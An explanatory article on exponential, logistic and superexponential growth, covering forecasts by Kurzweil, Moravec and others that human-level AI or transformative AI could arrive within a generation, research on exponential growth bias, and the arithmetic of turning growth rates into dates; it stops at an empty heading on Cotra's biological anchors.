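# Exponential Growth in Technology and the Claim That Predicted AI Futures Could Arrive Within a Generation

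## What does the claim say, and what must be true for it to hold?

Something grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Computers have improved in roughly this way for decades, and many people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) conclude from this that futures that sound remote, such as machines with human-level intelligence or an economy that runs mostly on machine labour, could arrive within a generation. A generation here means about 25 to 30 years, roughly the age gap between parents and their children. Counted from 2026, it would end between about 2051 and 2056.

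The best-known general form of the argument is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns". In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that people use the technology of each stage to build the next, so the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil argued that a new method then takes over and the growth continues.

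The same essay includes a version of the claim that spans almost exactly one generation. A Nobel laureate on a panel had said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that it would take a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but held that the rate doubles every decade, so that much progress would take only 25 calendar years. This estimate is slightly optimistic. It is exact if each decade is counted at the speed reached by its end, which gives 20 years' worth of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and 40 more in the first half of the third. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the same progress takes about 30 years. (Kurzweil also thought that the acceleration was itself speeding up, which would shorten the wait again.) Either figure fits inside a generation. But the calculation assumes that progress can be measured in units, and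 there is no agreed unit for technology as a whole.

### Exponential, superexponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase is always proportional to the amount already there. If it starts at x₀ and doubles every T years, it reaches x₀ × 2^(t/T) after t years. Exponential growth can be slow, although people often use the word to mean "fast". For example, GDP per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, which means it doubles about every 35 years, according to a report on growth from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation now named Coefficient Giving.

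The table sets this kind of growth beside three others, all starting from 1.

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (add 1 each time) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Exponential (double each time) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Logistic (ceiling at 100) | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 24.4 | 39.3 | 56.4 | 72.1 |
| Hyperbolic (a superexponential case) | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 8 | infinite |

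In the exponential row, each number is larger than all the earlier ones added together, so at any point most of the growth is recent. Kurzweil illustrates this with the story of the inventor of chess, who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Halfway through the board, the inventor has about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field, and the full board comes to 18 million trillion grains.

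A logistic curve, or S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, writes it as X′ = r(K − X)X. The speed of growth, X′, depends on both the amount already reached, X, and the room left below the ceiling, K − X (r is a constant). While X is small, K − X hardly changes, so growth is nearly exponential. In the table, the logistic and exponential values after three periods are 7.5 and 8, a gap that a small measurement error would hide. After eight periods, they are 72 and 256.

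In superexponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. The hyperbolic row is an extreme case, in which the first doubling takes four periods and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Since 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8, infinitely many doublings fit before period 8, and the formula has no finite value at that point. The row stays small until very late. At period 6 it has reached only 4, which is still below even the linear row.

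Sandberg describes both exponential and hyperbolic growth with the equation X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge and g is a constant. If the exponent φ is 1, knowledge grows exponentially. If φ is even slightly above 1, X goes to infinity at a finite date. Economists have tended to choose equations that rule this out, because nobody can have infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg thinks they dismiss the alternatives too quickly, since a formula can describe the present and the near future well but stop applying before it reaches infinity. Hardly anyone in this debate expects a literal infinity, and Kurzweil explicitly says he doesn't.

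A logarithmic scale makes these curves easy to tell apart, at least once they have diverged. On an ordinary axis, each mark adds the same amount (0, 5, 10, 15). MathBench's *Log transform straightens out exponential growth*, a university teaching page, explains that each mark on a logarithmic axis is the same factor above the last, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 are equally spaced. A quantity that doubles every period therefore climbs one mark per period, and its graph is a straight line. Algebraically, taking logarithms to base 2 turns x₀ × 2^(t/T) into log₂ x₀ + t/T, a line with slope 1/T. Hyperbolic growth bends upwards on the same axis, and logistic growth flattens out. Forecasters like such charts because they can read the doubling time off the slope and easily extend the line.

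### Which futures people have in mind

The least extreme predicted future is human-level AI, which *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) defines as AI at least as intelligent as an average human. Many people say "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) instead, and often define it more strictly. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a system counts as AGI only if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Someone could therefore expect AI to match an average human soon but AGI in that sense to take decades longer.

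Superintelligence is further off again. Chalmers, a philosopher, suggests a yardstick for it: an AI that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. (Writers often call the arrival of superintelligence "the singularity", but Sandberg lists nine meanings of that word, and only some of them involve superintelligence.)

Other people have in mind an economy run largely by machines. In a report, Open Philanthropy considered whether advanced AI could produce "explosive growth", meaning growth in world output of more than 30% a year. At 30% a year, output doubles in under three years and grows about 2,600-fold in 30 years. At 2% a year, it grows only about 1.8-fold in 30 years.

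Transformative AI is a broader term that covers all of these and some stranger cases. It means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) introduced it as Open Philanthropy's term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted it to include AI that lacks many human abilities but still changes society that much, for instance by speeding up science. Because that definition leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which an AI technology can meet in any of three ways. It could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that brings on such a revolution. It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. Or it could be the main driver of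 the revolution, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The comparison with the industrial revolution is meant literally. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history and found that the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The word "transformative" is commonly used more loosely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes consultants and managers discussing how AI transforms business, but judges that such effects fall far short of those of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

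### The argument in four premises

Chalmers set out his argument for superintelligence as numbered premises, because then one can see exactly what an opponent has to deny. The claim about a generation can have the same treatment:

1. Computing and AI ability grow exponentially.
2. The growth will last for as long as the prediction needs.
3. Some known or guessable level of ability is enough for the predicted future.
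4. Reaching that level changes the world soon afterwards.

Therefore the predicted future could arrive within a generation.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, so it is less likely than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41% chance. Whether 41% is low depends on what "could" means. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and considered that high enough to justify making AI risk a major priority for a foundation.

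If one premise is false, the conclusion no longer follows, although the predicted future might still arrive another way. Sandberg describes a way that doesn't require exponential growth, from a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Machine intelligence rises along a straight line, and people take little notice while it is far below their own. It then passes through the fairly narrow human range and seems to have appeared suddenly.

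Different kinds of evidence bear on the four premises. Measurement can settle whether computing has grown exponentially so far and, separately, whether AI ability has. Computing has natural units, such as operations per second per dollar, but ability does not, and Chalmers has to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligence can be compared between systems. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, describe how Kurzweil infers growth in AI ability from growth in computing. He argues that transistor counts, disk sizes, network capacity and pixels per dollar all follow similar curves, that AI belongs in the same category, and that AI should therefore follow a similar curve. Armstrong and his colleagues observe that people who argue this way rarely justify the grouping. Chalmers rejected the inference in 2010 because he thought the bottleneck was software,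 not hardware. Researchers now test AI ability directly, and their results are better evidence than the analogy.

Past measurements can't show that the growth will last, because logistic and exponential curves look alike early on. The relevant evidence is about physical limits, supplies of money and electricity, and what happened to earlier trends. Growth that uses up resources certainly can't stay exponential for ever. As Sandberg points out, even a civilisation that spread through space at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows only as the cube of time. But we can't use this limit to predict whether growth will last for the next 30 years. People might also stop the growth on purpose, or a war might stop it. Chalmers calls such things "defeaters" and adds "absent defeaters" to every premise of his argument.

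The premise about a sufficient level of ability is the easiest to overlook. A growth curve doesn't show where human-level AI begins, so the forecaster has to get that threshold from somewhere else. A popular choice is the processing power of the human brain. In 2016 Karnofsky, relying on a colleague's review of estimates of that power, thought affordable computers might already have reached it. Human-level AI had not arrived, which suggests that processing power alone was the wrong threshold, or at least an incomplete one.

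Evidence on whether the world changes soon after AI reaches the required level comes from economics, history and politics. Karnofsky's two definitions differ on this point. The short one requires an actual transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, while most of the detailed one concerns only what AI systems are *capable* of doing, and Karnofsky says that neither strictly implies the other. Muehlhauser does not assume that an impact of that size would be visible by the forecast date, only that it might be more or less locked in by then. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* gives an example of the gap between capability and impact. Governments with enough money could already carry out widespread surveillance in 2019, but whether that would permanently strengthen authoritarian rule depended more on politics than on technology.

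Chalmers did not use exponential growth to set a date in his own argument. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and he wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. "Within a generation" was a bold forecast then, but by late 2026 it had become a cautious one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace all of an AI company's human researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows things down. Google DeepMind's founder reportedly expects AGI within three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Many sceptics remain, as Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a round-up of such revised forecasts. The experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026 gave an 80% chance that most of the panel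 would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists in the strict sense above. If that happens, their median date for it is 2050. Together these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, about one generation away.

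## Why do people measure technological change in lifetimes, and does it mislead?

Technology as a whole has no agreed unit of measurement, so writers often use human lifetimes to convey how fast it changes. The best-known count, by the American journalist Alvin Toffler in *Future Shock* (1970), divides the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each. People spent 650 of them in caves. They have been able to communicate from one lifetime to the next through writing only in the last 70, masses of people have seen print only in the last six, and electric motors have been used only in the last two. Most of the goods in daily use in 1970 were developed during the 800th lifetime, which was then in progress.

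The Wright brothers flew in 1903 and astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, 66 years later, so many people lived through both. Max Roser, who founded the website Our World in Data, compares those 66 years with the 2.4 million years our ancestors took to get from stone tools to the control of fire. His long-run chart of technology starts with the first stone tools, 3.4 million years ago. On an even scale, the 5,000 years since the invention of writing take up about 0.15% of that timeline, yet they include most of the inventions anyone could name.

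In *The AI Revolution*, the blogger Tim Urban (2015) turned the same idea into a thought experiment about bringing someone from 1750 to the present, where the shock might kill them. He called the amount of progress needed to cause such a shock a "Die Progress Unit". He estimated that producing one took over 100,000 years in hunter-gatherer times, about 12,000 years between the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and a couple of hundred years since then.

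The sequence is too irregular to predict the next wait. The wait shrank about eightfold at the first step and about 45-fold at the second (counting 265 years from 1750 to 2015). Another eightfold cut would make the next wait about 30 years, and another 45-fold cut would make it six. Nobody can check the three estimates either, because they come from imagining how far ahead a time traveller would have to go to die of shock.

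There is still a good reason to count in lifetimes. Toffler quotes the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, who wrote that until the twentieth century social change was too slow for one person to notice in a lifetime. Crossing that line matters in practice. A trade that fades over five generations can shrink as its members retire, but someone whose trade disappears in mid-career has to learn another. A lifetime is therefore a sensible yardstick for how much adapting each person has to do. It is a poor one for the growth rate of technology. (It may also tempt forecasters to place great events within their own lives, a suspicion that one can test against old forecasts.)

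Toffler's count also depends on where it begins. If he had started with the first *Homo sapiens*, about 300,000 years ago, he would have counted about 4,800 lifetimes instead of 800. The most recent lifetime would then have looked six times as exceptional, even though nothing in it had changed.

### Twenty thousand years of progress in one century

Kurzweil's version looks more like a measurement. In 2001, he wrote that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress. A "year of progress" means what the world achieved in a year at the 2001 rate, and he assumed that the rate doubles every decade. The table shows the sum, with the start rounded to 2000.

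| Decade | Rate at start | Rate at end | Years of progress at the starting rate | Years of progress at the closing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000s | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 2010s | 2 | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 2020s | 4 | 8 | 40 | 80 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 2090s | 512 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 10,240 |
| Whole century | | | 10,230 | 20,460 |

If the rate of progress doubles every decade, counting each decade of a century at its starting rate gives 10 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10,000 years of progress at the century's initial rate. Counting each decade at its ending rate doubles the total to about 20,000 years, which is Kurzweil's figure. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 15,000 years. The further acceleration that Kurzweil expected would raise all three totals.

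The choice of doubling time matters far more than a factor of two. If the rate doubled every 20 years instead of every 10, the total under smooth growth would fall from about 15,000 years to about 900. The 15,000-year total is also a poor guide to change within a single generation, because half of it comes from the 2090s and less than 1% from the first 30 years.

Kurzweil adds that the twenty-first century will see almost a thousand times as much change as the twentieth. He counts the twentieth century as 25 years of progress in one essay and 20 in another, both reprinted in *15 year anniversary of the book the Singularity Is Near* (2020). The thousandfold figure restates the assumption of a doubling every decade, since ten doublings multiply anything by 1,024.

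Kurzweil measures progress in "paradigm shifts", major changes of method such as the printing press or the web, and judges its pace by how long they take. He puts this at a century or two around AD 1000 and a few years around 2001. If "a few" means three and the time had halved every decade, a paradigm shift would have taken 96 years in 1951 and 192 years in 1941, which is no faster than in AD 1000. That can't be right, given how quickly antibiotics and television spread. Kurzweil did think the halving used to be slower, but then the ten-year figure describes only a short recent period, and he used it to project a hundred years.

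Toffler reports a better-defined measure, from Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute. The average time from launch to peak production was 34 years for household appliances that reached the American market before 1920, and eight years for those launched between 1939 and 1959. This is evidence of faster adoption, but it probably exaggerates the change. Toffler's book came out in 1970, too early for an appliance launched in 1959 to show a 34-year wait, even if its production kept rising for that long.

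### The same method with other endpoints

Toffler's most striking figures are for the speed of travel. Camel caravans averaged 8 miles an hour in 6000 BC, and chariots reached about 20 by 1600 BC. Steam trains reached 100 in the 1880s, aircraft passed 400 by 1938 and doubled that within 20 years, and by the 1960s space capsules were circling the Earth at 18,000 miles an hour. Toffler wrote that on a graph, the line for the past generation would "leap vertically off the page".

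The futurist Andrew Curry, in *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (2020), objects that this does not compare like with like. A caravan's speed is an average over a long journey with cargo, while a capsule carries a few astronauts in orbit. Transport speeds have also stagnated since Toffler wrote. Airliners cruised at somewhat under 600 miles an hour around 1960, and today's are no faster. Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, retired in 2003.

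The Wright brothers' story changes in the same way if it starts at the Moon landing. The last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody walked there in the following 50 years. Generalising from a single lifetime, a person born in 1903 could conclude that flight advances at an astonishing pace, and a person born in 1969 that it hardly advances at all.

Some of Toffler's economic comparisons have the same weakness. He notes that French industrial production rose 5% between 1910 and 1939, but about 220% between 1948 and 1965. The earlier period includes a world war and the Great Depression, while the later one begins just after another world war, so much of its growth was recovery. Toffler also noted that output in the rich countries was doubling about every 15 years, and reasoned that it might grow 32-fold in a 70-year life. Curry observes that 1970 was almost the last time anyone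 could make such claims about the richer countries. At 2% a year, output grows only fourfold in 70 years. Curry thinks Toffler mistook the steepest part of an S-curve for a new normal.

The American economist Robert Gordon's comparison of home life also counts against the idea of constant acceleration. *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) describes how American city homes gained electricity, gas, running water, sewers and the telephone between 1870 and 1940. Later changes to the home were smaller, and a visitor from 1940 could find their way around a modern kitchen fairly quickly. Curry cites Gordon for the broader view that early twentieth-century inventions, from the car to the washing machine, transformed life far more than the computing and communications of the century's later decades did.

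Gordon's choice of the home is also selective. The visitor who coped with the kitchen would be baffled by a phone that translates speech. Slow progress in kitchens and aircraft is not evidence that computing has slowed, nor does fast progress in computing make aircraft faster. A fair test requires choosing what to measure first and then examining its whole record, including periods of little change.

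### Hurry, prepare or slow down

People who agree that change is very fast have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Kurzweil wants to hurry because billions of people suffer from disease and poverty, and he sees a "moral imperative" to develop technologies that could help them. He also has a more personal reason. He expected that medicine would soon add more than a year to life expectancy every year, so people who stayed healthy until then might avoid dying prematurely, and he placed his own generation "right on the edge". But if he is right that nobody can stop the process, there is little point in urging anyone to hurry. He compares ethical debates to stones in a stream that the water runs around.

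Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies. Kurzweil rejected this, but he roughly agreed with Joy about what was coming and usually defended him against critics who thought the dangers were technically remote. Toffler wanted to slow down for a different reason. He thought the speed of change was harmful whatever its direction, and that people who failed to control it would suffer a "massive adaptational breakdown".

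Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends that society start work on the hardest questions early, because if AI greatly speeds up technological change, there will be no time for long deliberation and slow trial and error. Choosing between these responses requires a view on whether speed is harmful in itself and whether anyone can control it, and lifetime comparisons don't help settle either question.

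Predicting that a technological change will come soon may not create a sense of urgency. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, the political scientists Menon and Zhang (2025) ran a survey experiment with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Some participants read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs by 2026, others read 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. People who read the imminent dates were not significantly more alarmed than people who read the distant one, and the nearer dates did not mobilise support for regulation or safety nets.

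### Experiments on exponential growth bias

Many of these arguments rest on the claim that people expect the recent pace of change to continue because an exponential curve looks like a straight line over a short time. Kurzweil calls this the "intuitive linear" view. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied a closely related error called exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become.

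Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a pollution index for five successive years and asked them to continue it by intuition. One series ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. It multiplied by about 2.7 each year, so five years later it would reach about 22,000. In such tasks, often two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value.

A simple formula fits these answers, as Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) explain in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. If the true series multiplies by e^b at each step, people continue it as though it multiplied by about e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2. They used a constant growth factor that was much too small, rather than drawing a straight line as Kurzweil's account would suggest. A β of 0.2 makes the expected doubling time five times too long, so a person with that bias expects something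 that doubles every year to grow fourfold in ten years, when it actually grows 1,024-fold.

How much people underestimate exponential growth depends partly on how the numbers are presented. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found that the error was much smaller when the series decreased instead of increased. Even then, only about a quarter of the people who saw numbers extrapolated correctly. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines accurately but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy.

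Stango and Zinman (2009) looked for the bias in household finance, using an American survey that asked people what they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate this implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 may well answer 20%. The correct rate is about 35%, because the borrower pays off the loan during the year and owes only about half of it on average. Most people underestimated the rate, and households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less. This is only indirect evidence about how people judge growth curves, because the gap in the example comes from the shrinking balance rather than compounding.

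Levy and Tasoff (2016) tested people's understanding of compounding more directly, using a sample representative of the US population and paying participants for accuracy. About a third ignored compounding altogether, as if interest never earned interest. A simple graphical aid did not reduce the bias.

In *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), the management researcher Nathan Meikle measured how the error changes with the growth rate. Meikle asked 455 Americans to guess, without calculating, what $1 in a bank would grow to after 20 and 40 years. Each person saw one of six growth rates, and the table gives results for four.

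| Growth per year | True value after 20 years | Share guessing too low | True value after 40 years | Share guessing too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61% | $45 | 79% |
| 25% | $87 | 79% | $7,523 | 88% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 98% | $11 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92% | $1.1 trillion | 95% |

At 10% a year, many people guessed too high, and the bias over 20 years was modest. At 50%, the typical guess for 20 years was only about $40. Computing and AI have some of the fastest growth rates measured, so intuition should be least reliable there.

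Knowing about the bias is not enough to avoid it. In an experiment on the spread of disease, reported in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020), 83% or 91% of participants, depending on the wording, expected other people to underestimate the number of cases, but participants still underestimated the growth themselves. Even a University of Kansas press release about the bias, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (2024), contains an underestimate, quoting Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than 184 billion dollars, when the correct figure is about 184 million billion.

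Some corrections work. Schonger and Sele found that people made smaller errors when they heard a doubling time instead of a daily growth rate. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) also showed that correcting the error can change people's views on policy.

### From the bias to judgements about AI

These experiments are good evidence that people underestimate the future growth of a *given* exponential, but they provide no evidence that any particular trend will continue. The bank in Meikle's question promises the same return every year, whereas nobody has promised that a technology will keep improving at a constant rate. Outside the laboratory, expecting growth to slow down is often sensible, because many exponential trends turn out to be the early part of a logistic curve. Schonger and Sele (2021)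 themselves note in *Intuition and exponential growth* that logistic models may be more appropriate for the long run.

The bias also applies less clearly to predictions about AI. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 Americans when computers would be able to do various tasks. The median answer for beating professional poker players was 2020, and 7% of people said it would never happen, although computers had already done it that year. This shows that people were out of date, which doesn't require them to misjudge exponential growth. Meikle then asked 388 people for the dates of future milestones, expecting later answers than AI experts had given, but the public's median answers were earlier. For a 50% chance of machines that could do most human jobs, the public's median was 2040 and the experts' was 2045. For a computer passing an hour-long Turing test, a conversation in which a judge can't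 tell it from a person, the public's median was 2030 and the experts' was 2040.

In another of Meikle's studies, 802 people chose how far computers were ahead of or behind humans in intelligence, and how fast computers were improving. Someone who put computers a thousandfold behind and chose 50% a year was then told that, at this rate, computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement with such results was 4.29. In a second group, which compared computers with chimpanzees, it was 4.54. Meikle attributes the gap to motivated reasoning, in which people resist conclusions they dislike. That may be right, but the gap is small, and both groups slightly agreed on average. People could also reasonably doubt that any growth rate would last for 50 years.

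Writers on AI sometimes go straight from people's bias towards expecting linear change to a forecast. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this bias, suggests that AI may be another case of it, and extrapolates from a seven-month doubling time to AI about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. In the same month, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and found that the fastest growth had already passed. They presented this to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a forecast of their own. Experiments on human intuition cannot show which of the two curves is right.

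METR's later results suggest that growth had not begun to level off, at least in the short run. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey in April 2026, the best AI system could do software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours, with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' forecast looked too low within weeks, even though they had assumed that exponential growth would continue at about its usual rate.

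## How is a growth rate turned into a date?

A growth rate doesn't give a date by itself. The forecaster also has to choose a threshold, the level at which they expect the predicted event, and measure where the same quantity stands today. Dividing the threshold by today's level gives the ratio R, which is how many times larger the quantity must become. Growing R-fold takes log₂ R doublings, and each one takes the doubling time T, so:

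years to wait = T × log₂ R

If R is 8 and the doubling time is two years, the quantity has to double three times, which takes six years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so each factor of a thousand in the gap takes almost exactly ten doublings. The table gives the wait in years for some typical gaps.

| Gap (R) | Doublings | T = 6 months | T = 1 year | T = 18 months | T = 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
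| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 1 million | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

An error in the threshold adds or removes a fixed number of doublings. Setting the threshold 1,000 times too low makes the predicted date about ten doublings too early, which is 10 years if the doubling time is one year, but 25 years, or a generation, if it is 2.5 years. An error in the doubling time scales the entire wait in proportion. If the threshold is a trillion times the current level, assuming a doubling time of one year when it is 18 months makes the date about 20 years too early.

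Forecasters often combine several trends by adding their doublings per year, which works because the growth factors multiply. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years (0.4 doublings a year) and budgets double every two years (0.5), the computing power a project can afford doubles 0.9 times a year, or about once every 13 months. The formula also assumes that the doubling time, T, stays constant. If it is shrinking, the forecaster has to add up the time each doubling takes.

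### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec applied this method to the human brain for more than twenty years. In a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he judged that computers were about a million times too weak to match the brain and that engineers could close the gap in ten years, partly because existing technology could already supply more power than people were using. A millionfold gap is 20 doublings, so closing it in ten years requires a doubling every six months. Moravec later estimated that computing power at a given price was doubling only every two years when he wrote the essay. At that rate, closing the gap would have taken 40 years.

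His threshold came from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose circuits scientists understood best. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, sets out the arithmetic:

1. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movements at a time, and repeats them about ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion instructions a second.
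4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

Ten years earlier, in *Mind Children*, Moravec had used the same figure of a billion for the retina but reached only 10 trillion for the brain, a figure he repeated in *The Universal Robot*. He explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the estimates differ because he first scaled up by the number of neurons and later by volume. Either choice is defensible, but switching from neurons to volume adds more than three doublings to the wait.

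The date depends even more on the price of the computer that has to reach the threshold. In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations a second. He expected $10 million supercomputers to reach that speed before 2010, but $1,000 personal computers to reach it only by 2030. Both dates assume the same growth trend.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. He based his forecast on cheap machines, which he expected to match the brain in the 2020s. In another essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he estimated that the personal computers of 1999 needed a million times more power to match the brain. Computing power per dollar had doubled every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. Closing the gap would take 30 years at the 1980s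 rate and 20 at the 1990s rate, which matches Moravec's estimate of "two or three decades".

Moravec had some evidence that hardware was holding AI back. Researchers' computers ran at about a million instructions a second through the 1970s and 1980s. When they reached 100 million in the mid-1990s, robots began to do things that had been hopeless before, such as driving long distances at speed. But in Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked which computers mattered. If progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, a laboratory could speed it up by firing most of its researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depends on the largest machine, the date should be calculated from supercomputers, which in 1998 already had about a thirtieth of the brain's estimated computing power. The fastest supercomputers passed Moravec's higher estimate for the brain by about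 2005, but this did not lead to human-level AI.

Moravec expected intelligence to appear some time after the hardware did. He thought that most human know-how is unconscious, and that robots would have to acquire it in stages, much as animals did. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that machines running at 100 trillion instructions a second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, two decades or more after such machines became cheap. He used the formula to date the hardware and his own judgment to estimate how much longer the software would take.

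### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power to be much higher, at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2001 and 10¹⁶ in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The 2001 figure is 2,000 times Moravec's first estimate, or about 11 doublings. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023 and computers to pass the Turing test by 2029, which left a few years to develop the software.

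The book's second date, 2045, is for the singularity. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed the calculation behind it:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ operations a second.
2. The world by then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. Each year's new computers therefore add 10²⁶ operations a second.
3. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶.
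4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ operations a second, so each year's new computers add 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil did not place the singularity in the early 2030s, because he thought the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. AI Impacts found this puzzling, since producing the equivalent of every human brain each year already sounds disruptive. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) adds that Kurzweil never explains why the milestone should be a billionfold expansion rather than a millionfold or trillionfold one.

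The choice of threshold hardly matters, though, because Kurzweil assumes such fast growth. To get from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about 15 years, price-performance has to double every six months, so a threshold 1,000 times higher or lower moves the date by only five years. The doubling time is more doubtful. At a 2000 meeting, recorded in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil said that computing power had doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end, and that he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. If it had stayed at one year, the same 30 doublings would have put the singularity in the early 2060s. *Halfway to the Singularity* points out that, by Kurzweil's own later data, $1,000 bought about 100 times less computing power in 2023 than he had forecast.

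Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, because brain-scanning resolution and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year, and working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that he never converted these trends into an estimate in years, so they don't show that the software would be ready when the hardware was. More detailed scans also don't necessarily bring a proportionate increase in understanding. The AI systems that later became good at conversation relied little on brain scans, so even if Kurzweil's 2029 date turns out to be right, it won't be for the reason he gave.

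*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) recounts another problem that Yudkowsky put to Kurzweil after a talk in about 2004. Kurzweil's charts continued smoothly for decades after computers matched people. Yudkowsky asked why hardware would keep to the trend set by human researchers once machines could do research thousands of times faster. Kurzweil answered that this faster research was what would keep the trend going, so in his view the projected acceleration already included it. Yudkowsky thought that a trend produced by human minds would break once other minds took over.

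The method works better when the forecaster has a good way to set the threshold. For chess, Kurzweil worked out how many moves ahead a player must look to be world champion, and when special-purpose computers would be fast enough to search that far. His estimate was 1998, and a computer beat the champion in 1997. Nobody has a similar rule for how much computing power it takes to run a company or discover a drug.

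### Cotra's biological anchors

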